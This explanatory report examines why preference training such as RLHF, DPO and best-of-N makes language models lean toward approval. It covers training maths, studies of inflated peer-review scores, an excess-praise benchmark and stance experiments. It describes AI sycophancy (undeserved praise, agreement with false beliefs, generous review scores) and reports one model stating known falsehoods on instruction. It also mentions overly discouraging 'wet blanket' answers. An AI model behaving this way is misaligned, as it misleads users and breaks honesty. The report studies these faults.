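# Why preference training instills approval more easily than criticism

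## What preference training does, and what approval and criticism mean here

Preference training means tuning a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that people like to use. Models trained this way have a reputation for praising weak work, agreeing with mistaken users, framing things positively, and taking critical positions less readily. Whether and how the training causes this depends on how it works.

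### The stages of training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with Florida's governor, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of office, then stops.

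Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers show the model example answers, and it learns to imitate them token by token. The resulting model is usually the starting point for preference training. Papers call it the reference policy or, loosely, the base policy.

Then the developers collect comparisons. A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Most people can choose, but hardly anyone could write down a rule for scoring goldfish poems, which is why developers collect choices instead of scores. Lambert notes that in most of the popular open datasets for direct preference methods, the rater is a strong language model.

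From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single number. The standard recipe assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. So the reward model learns only how a critical answer compares with the sort of answer that raters saw beside it, not whether it is good or bad in itself.

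The last step optimises the language model against those scores. According to Lambert, training InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, took roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 100,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model and another 100,000 prompts for the optimisation. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, and added a stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used checkable problems for most of its reinforcement learning and added preference reward models only at the end. Preference training is therefore one of several methods used to train a current model, and one cannot tell from a finished chatbot's manners alone which method produced them.

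### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

Three methods of optimisation come up again and again in the research on approval.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm also penalises the model more the further it moves from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what people want, so without this penalty the model would learn to produce whatever answers the reward model overrates.

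Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes training the language model on the preference pairs themselves, with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Lambert points out that it can therefore lower the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more.

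Best-of-N does not change the model's weights. It draws N answers from the model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means a harder search for reward. It usually stays closer to the starting model than PPO, which Lambert describes as moving much farther away.

### The idealised result of training

PPO and DPO aim at the same target, a model that earns a high average reward without straying too far. In symbols, they maximise

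average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β reduces the penalty for distance, so training can push the model hard towards high scores.

This problem has an exact solution if one ignores the limits of real networks and real data. Put both terms under a single average, and the objective turns into a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between the new model and one particular distribution. That divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two coincide. So the best possible model is that distribution:

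new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. This kind of training makes high-scoring answers more likely than they were under the starting model.

Raising β has opposite effects in different papers, depending on where the formula puts it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes the formula as above, so a larger β means more pressure, and every β below follows that convention. Many others, including *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and Lambert's book, attach β to the penalty instead. Their formula has exp(r/β), so a larger β means less pressure.

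Now sort the possible answers to a prompt into approving and critical ones. Suppose that all approving answers share one score, a, and that all critical answers share another, c. If the starting model approves with probability p, then

new chance of approval = p × exp(β × a) / Z

new chance of criticism = (1 − p) × exp(β × c) / Z

Divide one by the other and Z drops out:

new odds of approval = old odds of approval × exp(β × (a − c))

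The difference a − c is the reward gap. If raters choose the approving answer in 60 out of 100 pairs that set an approving answer against a critical one, the reward gap under Bradley-Terry is about 0.41. With β = 1, a model that starts out approving half the time ends up approving 60% of the time, as often as the raters did. With β = 5, it ends up approving 88% of the time, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

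Real scores vary within each group, and Shapira and colleagues prove more general results that allow for this. Real training also only approximates the formula. PPO comes close if it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Best-of-N follows a different rule because it uses only the ranking of the answers, not the size of the gap between their scores. In the two-score case above, if approval scores higher by any amount, best-of-4 from an evenly split model would return an approving answer 94% of the time, since it returns a critical one only when all four draws are critical.

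The tilt multiplies probabilities, so it cannot create an answer that the starting model would never give. A model with no chance of criticising stays that way under any reward, and one that criticises once in a million answers will rarely produce a criticism for PPO to reinforce.

### Four kinds of approval

"Approval" covers at least four things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

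| Kind | An approving answer | A critical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Happy to go through this with you!" | The same content, delivered coldly |
| Praise of the user or their work | "Your opening paragraph is excellent." | "Your opening paragraph buries the point." |
| Agreement with the user's claim | The user thinks 18 − 12 is 5, and the answer gives 5 | The answer gives 6 |
| Supportive stance on a topic | Asked about charging drivers to enter the city centre, the answer argues for the charge | The answer argues against it |

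A response can express approval in one respect and criticism in another. "Good try, but it's 6" is cheerful but corrects the user. An editor can admire an essay and still reject its thesis. If a user writes that a carbon tax is a terrible idea and the model says so too, it opposes the policy but agrees with the user.

Stance causes the most trouble because researchers score it against the topic, not the user. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into support, neutral and oppose. One of its prompts asks whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration. An answer of "yes" goes along with the question but counts as opposition to immigration. A rise in supportive stances is therefore weak evidence about agreement with users, unless one also knows what the users thought.

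Some evidence suggests that models represent these behaviours separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal activations over answers that showed a behaviour and over answers that did not, and took the difference as a direction for that behaviour. The directions for praise and for agreement with false claims were close to perpendicular. Adding either direction to the activations increased that behaviour and left the other nearly unchanged. The main experiments were tightly controlled, using arithmetic and simple facts with praise that the researchers had inserted, but the separation also held in unscripted conversations over several turns.

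Tone and agreement are separable behaviours, but training a model on tone alone can change how often it agrees with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). Studying tone and agreement separately therefore requires holding one of them fixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does this by giving its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots the same instructions on tone.

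None of the four kinds is a fault in itself, since good work deserves praise and true claims deserve agreement. Sycophancy is approval that a model gives because the user seems to want it, beyond what the facts or the quality of the work justify. How much praise is excessive depends on who is asking. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, treat hearty congratulations on a simple sum as fitting for a five-year-old and excessive for an engineer. Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a fragmented construct, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) recommends plainer labels such as "agreeableness bias" for any study that has not measured how people perceive the answers. That seems right, so this report uses "approval" as the neutral word.

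### The claim and its two readings

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes one of the strongest cases that preference training inherently favours agreement. A rater has to combine many considerations, such as accuracy, tone and length, into one choice. Agreement with the user tends to go with perceived quality, so these choices still favour it, and Cheng holds that no amount of preference data can fix this. The paper offers no new experiments, and plausibility is not enough to support a claim this strong. Each comparison also includes a rejected answer, so if raters reliably chose the correction over the flattering mistake, the same training formula would make the model more likely to correct people.

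The claim that preference training instills approval more easily than criticism can mean two things. It can mean that models approve more after preference training than before, or that the same amount of training moves a model further when it rewards approval than when it rewards criticism. The first could be true and the second false if raters simply chose approval more often, since a different set of choices would then have produced critical models just as readily. Testing the second requires training on the same pairs twice, with the labels swapped the second time, as Bhatia and colleagues did with supporting and opposing answers.

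The odds formula is symmetric between approval and criticism. A reward gap in favour of approval multiplies the odds of approval by some factor, and an equal gap in favour of criticism divides them by the same factor, so the log-odds shift by the same amount in either direction.

In percentage points, the two shifts are usually unequal. Suppose a model approves 80% of the time, with the same gap of 0.41 and β = 5. Rewarding approval raises its approval rate to 97%, a gain of 17 points, while rewarding criticism lowers it to 35%, a drop of 45 points. Rewarding criticism moves the model much further but leaves it less one-sided, at 65% critical compared with 97% approving. A report that one direction is "easier" therefore means little unless it is clear whether "easier" refers to the size of the change or the final rate, and on which scale.

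There are four explanations for models' lean toward approval, and more than one may be true. The first is that the starting model is already likely to approve before any rater's choice affects it. The second is that raters choosing between two answers tend to pick the approving one, which makes the reward gap positive. The third is that people soften criticism and avoid blunt disagreement out of politeness, and models may learn this norm both from the text they imitate and from the people who judge them. The fourth is that reward models may score approving answers higher than the raters' choices warrant.

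## How strongly trained models lean towards approval

A language model that approves of nearly everything may have low standards, or it may have judged mostly good work. One can't tell which from the approval rate without knowing the quality of that work. Even then, one has to consider separately how well the model tells good work from bad and how good something must seem before the model approves of it.

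### Discrimination and the approval threshold

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 papers, 50 sound and 50 flawed. Reviewer A approves 45 of the sound papers and 20 of the flawed ones, while Reviewer B approves 49 and 35, respectively. B's higher approval of flawed papers doesn't by itself show that B is worse at spotting flaws, because B also approves more of the sound papers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, leads to a different answer. In this model, a reviewer forms an impression of each paper's quality. Impressions vary, but sound papers make a better impression on average than flawed ones. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a reviewer who cannot tell sound papers from flawed ones has a d′ of zero. The reviewer approves every paper whose impression is above a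 certain level, called the approval threshold.

If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, one can work out d′ from the approval rates:

d′ = z(share of sound papers approved) − z(share of flawed papers approved)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Reviewer A: z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53

Reviewer B: z(0.98) − z(0.70) = 2.05 − 0.52 = 1.53

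A and B discriminate equally well, but B's threshold is a little under 0.8 standard deviations lower than A's. Raising it by that much would produce A's results. A third reviewer, C, approves 42 sound papers and 42 flawed ones. C has the same overall approval rate as B, 84%, but a d′ of zero, so no change of threshold would help C tell sound papers from flawed ones.

Preference training could turn a reviewer like A into one like B. If the reward gap in favour of approval is the same for sound and flawed papers, training multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor for both. With a gap of 0.41 and β of about 3.4, that factor is 4, and A would then approve about 49 sound papers and 36 flawed ones. If raters rewarded approval of sound papers and criticism of flawed ones, the same training would make A better at telling them apart.

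### Peer review

Peer review is the best-documented case, because some conferences publish the scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. One is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Human verdicts are an inconsistent standard for comparison, though. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference, which found that a different committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that one committee accepted.

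Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They gave the models the conference's guidelines and the manuscripts as first submitted, which were the versions the human reviewers had seen. They also counted reviews with a strong endorsement, meaning a phrase such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication", although they had not asked the models to decide on acceptance.

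| Reviewer | Mean score, accepted papers | Mean score, rejected papers | Difference | Reviews with a strong endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | 44 of 192 (23%) |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | 47 of 50 (94%) |

All three models scored the papers far higher than people did, and only GPT-5's scores tracked quality closely enough to be useful. Llama gave accepted and rejected papers the same 8 out of 10, much as reviewer C would. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.62. Dividing each difference in the table by the spread of scores within the groups gives a rough counterpart of d′, which is about 0.9 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for people. This comparison favors people because their figure averages nearly four reviewers per paper and the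 conference used those same scores to make its decisions.

The endorsement counts need to be adjusted for review length. Human reviews averaged 454 words, Llama's 1,893 and GPT-5's 3,447. If endorsements appeared at the same rate per word as in human reviews, about two-thirds of Llama's reviews and 86% of GPT-5's would contain one. This assumption is crude because reviewers usually endorse a paper once, near the end. Still, it suggests that the counts are good evidence that Llama is unusually enthusiastic, but weak evidence that GPT-5 is.

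GPT-5 gave high marks despite finding many faults. Its reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews, and covered 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that Fichtl and colleagues' analysis classed as essential. Measured only by the amount of criticism, it would have ranked as the harshest reviewer of all.

The language models in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) consistently called the papers they reviewed well written and easy to follow, so an author who received that praise learned nothing from it about the writing.

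Zhu and colleagues used one model, GPT-5-mini, to score many more papers, 1,441 from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its scores averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for people. The inflation was concentrated in weaker papers. The model scored ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 higher than people did by 2.48 points, but scored those with an average of 7.5 lower by 0.34.

Any imprecise reviewer would show some of that pattern. A reviewer who scored at random around the human average would also overrate weak papers, but would underrate strong ones about as badly. GPT-5-mini's errors were much larger on weak papers than on strong ones, which suggests that it also scored papers about one point too high in general.

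Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini rated 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers as acceptable. That figure overstates the problem because they counted any score of 5 or more as acceptable, and a 5 on ICLR's scale means slightly below the acceptance threshold.

How much of the lift can instructions remove? The prompt behind these results already demanded criticism and gave the model a reference paper for each score. Zhu and colleagues tried two variations:

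| Prompt | Papers scored 5 or below | Papers scored 6 | Papers scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference papers | 3% | 31% | 66% |
| Reference papers supplied | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| Model told to be a tough evaluator | 20% | 73% | 7% |

Reference papers raised the share of scores at 5 or below from 3% to 18%. The instruction to be tough turned most of the 8s into 6s, but the share at 5 or below reached only 20%. The average fell by about a point compared with the reference-paper prompt, so the threshold does move. But a reviewer who gives 73% of papers the same score probably isn't any better at telling them apart. Under neutral instructions, scores are generous again. In *Gen-Review* (2025), a large collection of AI-written ICLR reviews, only 35 of the reviews written under a neutral prompt put a paper below the acceptance line, and the most common score was 8.

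Most reviewers who use a language model still decide on the score themselves. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied how this assistance relates to scores in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They identified assisted reviews statistically, from word frequencies. Nearly 11,000 ICLR papers had at least one assisted and one unassisted review, and the assisted reviews of these papers gave scores about a quarter of a point higher. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points when a separate human reviewer had given the paper 3 or less, and it disappeared for good papers.

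Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a model may already be more hurried or more lenient than others. So Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. Almost all its scores were between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper. For ICLR 2025 papers written without detectable AI help, its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human ones. The increase was much smaller in AI-assisted reviews, which suggests that reviewers correct most of the model's upward bias, or use the model only to write up a judgement they have already made.

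In the same experiment, GPT-4o was too strict when it judged papers from other people's reviews, although it had been too generous as a reviewer itself. Sharma and colleagues gave it all the reviews of 230 papers and had it make the final decisions, as a senior reviewer would. It accepted 44 papers, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted.

The model is therefore not always lenient. Sharma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have applied the decision thresholds too strictly, or may not have known what scores usually earn acceptance. What it was given to read may also matter. When reviewing a paper, GPT-4o had to weigh the authors' case for their own work, whereas for the final decision it started from objections that people had already written.

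### Praise beyond what the work deserves

In peer review, the paper's author is not the person using the model, so generous scores show approval but not necessarily sycophancy. SyPr, a June 2026 benchmark by Vennemeyer and colleagues, measures excessive praise addressed to the user.

They define praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. "I understand why you feel that way" does not count, because it offers sympathy without evaluating anything. "That is a brilliant insight" does. A language model labels each sentence of an answer as praise or not and rates the intensity of any praise from 0 to 1, and the ratings add up to the amount of praise given. The benchmark then compares this with the amount that the situation warrants:

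excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The more a contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user, the more praise it warrants. Quality scores come from existing tests. A correct answer in mathematics, chemistry or economics scores 1 and a wrong one 0, while moral reasoning is scored with a rubric. The benchmark also includes pseudo-profound statements such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Combining the contributions with users of different abilities gives 13,200 test cases. In half of them, the user adds "What do you think?".

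| Model | Excessive praise, all cases | Without the question | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The two open-weight models (Qwen3 and DeepSeek) praise excessively about twice as often as the other two. The order of Claude and GPT-5.4 is less certain. With equal numbers of cases in both conditions, the overall rate should be the average of the last two columns. This holds for three of the models, but GPT-5.4's columns average about 11%, which is lower than Claude's rate. When Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves judged 1,000 answers from these two models, they also found slightly more excessive praise from Claude, 18.6% against 17.0%.

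Subject matter makes a far bigger difference than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of chemistry cases and 1.3% of economics cases, but in 41.9% of moral reasoning cases. The moral reasoning figure was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one case, a user presented as a therapist gave a shallow reason why being a physician is moral, and Claude replied that most people would not naturally arrive at such an answer. Most of the excessive praise similarly called ordinary contributions insightful or nuanced. Praise for getting something right was much less likely to be excessive.

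An excess score never goes below zero, so a model that praised nobody would get a perfect result, however good the work. It is therefore also necessary to know whether praise increases with merit. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise rose almost 200-fold, while GPT-5.4's praise rose about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87.

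The 200-fold figure should not be taken literally, because the data do little to fix the upper end of the scale. Once the warranted amount of praise exceeds what any model gives, the excess is zero, and raising the warranted amount further doesn't change it. The result at the lower end is more secure, with all four models giving noticeable praise to contributions that deserved almost none.

The exact rates also depend on who judges the answers. Two experienced schoolteachers judged them independently, and their agreement was 0.58 with each other and 0.45 on average with the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outsiders can recognise excessive praise, but a difference of a few percentage points between models means little.

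### What the laboratories report about newer models

Developers have reported improvement since 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, citing OpenAI's own account, says the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update was so flattering that OpenAI soon withdrew it. Later that year, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy in GPT-5.

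Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). The scores come from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits of model behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, still praised excessively in 12% of SyPr cases. Overall sycophancy scores can improve a great deal while one kind of approval remains common.

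Anthropic reports a further marked drop in sycophancy from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its name for answers that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A higher threshold for approval would produce this combination, with fewer undeserved compliments and more undeserved discouragement. Better judgement of what deserves approval would reduce both. The increase in wet-blanket responses was small, so Sonnet 5 may have both a higher threshold and better judgement, but separate scores for the two faults are not enough to tell.

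Progress has not been uniform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) tells it to assert something it knows is false, it complies more often if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. The model is following instructions rather than flattering a user, but it still fails to contradict a false claim.

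These reports are relevant to Cheng's argument that no amount of preference data can remove the pull towards agreement. Sycophancy has fallen in Anthropic's models even though the company still employs crowd workers for "preference selection". Cheng could reply that other parts of the training caused the fall. Successive models differ in data, size and method, so comparing them cannot show which change made the difference.

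### Before and after preference training

Almost everything above compares a finished model with people, with a standard that people set, or with another finished model. These comparisons can show that a model leans towards approval and by how much, but not which stage of training caused it. Finding the cause requires testing the same model immediately before and after preference training, ideally on both sound and flawed work, to separate changes in how readily it approves work from changes in how well it tells sound work from flawed. None of the peer review studies did this.

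Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, gave models the first part of a conversation and had them estimate the probability of various outcomes. GPT-4 underestimated the probability of negative emotional outcomes, such as personal attacks and unhappy speakers, by about 11 percentage points, and Llama-2-chat 70B did so by about 6. Across all outcomes, both were off by little more than one point, so they did not generally guess low.

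This is an unusually clean measurement of optimism, because the forecasts could be compared with how the conversations actually ended. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that preference training may be responsible, because raters presumably dislike emotional conflict. But they did not test the models before that training, and one of their own results complicates the explanation. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had also put through preference training, showed almost no such bias, so preference training alone does not reliably produce it. Forecasting a quarrel between strangers is also quite different from approving of a user's work.

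In an early comparison of training stages in 2022, Anthropic researchers had models complete sentences about people of different races and religions, with openings such as "The Atheist man was very", and scored the results with an automatic sentiment classifier. The RLHF models' completions were much more positive than those of plain language models, and the shift appeared for every group.

The comparison comes closer to identifying the cause than the peer review studies do, but it has gaps. The classifier was unreliable. It gave a score near zero to a sentence that described an atheist as sceptical of dogma and guided by reason and observation, which few readers would call hostile. The researchers also measured sentiment towards third parties, which is closest to tone and is weak evidence about praise or agreement. Where they specify the starting model for RLHF, it is a version already trained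 to behave like a helpful assistant rather than the plain language model, so some of the extra warmth may have come from that earlier step. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances at successive stages of training, so they can separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training more directly.

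## The view that approval is easier because the starting model already leans that way

A model that approves most of the time before preference training begins needs only a mild reward to end up approving nearly always. Training it to criticize that consistently requires a much larger change. On this view, raters don't have to favor approval, because rewards of the same strength have unequal results when the model already leans one way. The fullest evidence comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who tracked models' stances through training and then rewarded each side in turn.

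### The same pairs, rewarded both ways

They started from four pretrained models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 human-written examples. They then applied preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that makes no comparison with the starting model and pushes the average log-probability of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one by a set margin.

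To measure stances, Bhatia and colleagues took prompts written by people in 75 countries, kept those that call for a value judgement, and drew 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates to get each model's stance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also labelled 25,000 of the answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

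Popular preference datasets rarely pair a supporting answer with an opposing one, so the team had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one of each for 9,453 prompts. They trained the starting model with the supporting answers marked as preferred, then trained the same starting model again with the labels swapped.

The paper's main example is the 3-billion-parameter Llama on immigration, after SFT on WildChat. When support was the preferred side, DPO raised support by 0.53, or 53 percentage points. For the reversed run, the paper describes a shift only partway towards opposition and gives the figure 0.46, mislabelled as a change in support. The full results by topic show that 0.46 is the rise in *opposition*, while support fell by 6 points. Opposition fell by 2 points in the first run, so it must have started at 2% or more, and it ended the reversed run at roughly half of all answers.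 The asymmetry between gains of 53 and 46 points is modest.

The other two methods had smaller effects. PPO left support unchanged when rewarded for support and lowered it by 2 points when rewarded for opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points in the first case and opposition by 2 points in the second.

Immigration is only one topic, and averaging the published changes over all 11 gives a less tidy picture:

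| Starting model | Method | Support gained when rewarded (points) | Opposition gained when rewarded (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | DPO | 42 | 49 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | SimPO | 17 | 1 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | PPO | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | DPO | 44 | 23 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | SimPO | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | PPO | −2 | 1 |
| One model after Alpaca | DPO | 11 | 27 |
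| One model after Alpaca | SimPO | 2 | 2 |
| One model after Alpaca | PPO | 5 | 36 |

The last three rows cover one model because the paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it is unclear which model the numbers belong to.

Support was much easier to instil than opposition with SimPO after WildChat, and with DPO in Qwen. Opposition gained more with DPO in Llama, and far more with PPO after Alpaca. The immigration result does not prove that models learn support more readily, because immigration was one of five topics, out of 11, on which DPO favoured support in that model.

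The scoring also adds noise. On family values, for example, the "opposing" answers defended traditional families, and a judge asked about "family and relationship values" could easily count that as support. Support on that topic rose by 18 points in the Llama run meant to lower it.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute DPO's behaviour to its gradient, the signal that updates the model, which they say is strongest when the starting model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. The DPO loss doesn't work that way at the first step, because it measures each answer's probability against the starting model, and the trained model is still identical to it. Every pair therefore gets the same weight, however unlikely its preferred answer was.

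Their results on abortion are also evidence against that explanation. After training on WildChat, Llama must have answered neutrally at least 86% of the time, because DPO later reduced neutral answers by 86 points. Similar reasoning implies that it opposed abortion in at most 9% of answers, yet DPO raised opposition by 90 points.

### What the odds formula predicts

The starting lean can matter even if the gradient favors neither direction, because equal shifts in log-odds produce unequal changes in percentage points. If a model approves 80% of the time, multiplying its odds of approval by 4 raises approval by 14 points, to 94%, while dividing them by 4 raises criticism by 30 points, but only to 50%. To reach 94% criticism, training would have to divide the odds by 64, a shift three times as large in log-odds.

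With only two kinds of answer, the side the starting model doesn't favour should always gain at least as many points as the side it does. The PPO result after Alpaca fits this, since that starting model already leaned towards support and had little room to move further. But after WildChat, SimPO raised support by 17 points and opposition by 1, which doesn't fit.

Neutral answers explain why approval is easier to instill than criticism. Suppose a model supports a topic in 30% of its answers, opposes it in 3% and stays neutral in the other 67%. Training multiplies the weight of the rewarded stance by some factor and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

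| Factor | Support, if rewarded | Opposition, if rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 30% | 3% |
| 4 | 63% | 11% |
| 100 | 98% | 76% |

At a factor of 4, support gains 33 points and opposition only 8. At a factor of 100, opposition has gained more, 73 points compared with 68 for support. Light training adds more to a stance the model already takes fairly often, because a small multiple of a tiny share is still tiny, but with heavier training the rare stance catches up.

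Llama's results after WildChat fit this pattern, with a large advantage for support under SimPO and none under DPO. DPO probably trained the model more heavily, because its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was 20 times that of SimPO or PPO. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable across methods, but a gap that wide makes it risky to attribute the difference in results to the algorithms themselves, as the paper does.

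The starting model's lean toward approval gives approval an advantage when training is limited, and a higher final rate under the same training pressure. It does not make criticism unresponsive to training.

### What ordinary preference data did

Developers seldom train on pairs built to disagree. Bhatia and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs whose answers were rated for helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities. They report the changes for three topics. Each cell below gives the change in support, then the change in opposition, in percentage points.

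| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, +1 | +7, +6 | +11, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, 0 | +2, +10 | +18, −1 |
| Climate change action | +20, −1 | +1, +10 | +27, −3 |

The paper calls this minimal drift and concludes that preference training mostly keeps the stances that SFT set. Most of the changes from preference training are small compared with those from SFT, which raised Llama's neutral answers on abortion by 73 points. The chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback also tend to take the same stance and differ in style, so the data contained little that could shift the model's stances.

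The same numbers can also be read less reassuringly. Support rose in all nine cells, by 11 points on average, while opposition rose by an average of 2 points and clearly increased only under DPO. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points with ordinary data, and by 24 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama with synthetic pairs built to reward support. "Minimal" is a poor description of some of these changes, because the accidental effect was as large as the deliberate one.

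Support rose in all nine cells, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the cells share a dataset and three related topics. The rises also don't necessarily mean that UltraFeedback rewards support. Almost all of the gain came from neutral answers, many of which open by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, and raters who care about helpfulness may give such answers lower scores. If the earlier model with 30% support, 3% opposition and 67% neutral answers had the weight of its neutral answers halved and the other weights left unchanged, support would rise to 45% and opposition to 4.5%. A reward for taking *any* position would therefore raise support by 15 points, because support was the more common position to begin with.

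This would account for PPO and SimPO. DPO needs something else, since on immigration and climate it raised opposition far more than support.

### Criticism that the model never samples

PPO can reinforce criticism only when the model happens to write some, which may be uncommon from a lopsided start. If a critical answer to some prompt has a 1% chance, then the chance that a batch of eight answers contains at least one is

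1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077, or about 8%

In 92% of batches, every answer approves. The reward model can rank them by style or accuracy, but nothing in the batch shows that criticism would have scored higher. If each answer had a 20% chance of being critical, 83% of batches would include a critical answer. DPO avoids the problem because someone supplies both answers in each pair, which may be why it could raise opposition to abortion from under 10% to at least 90%.

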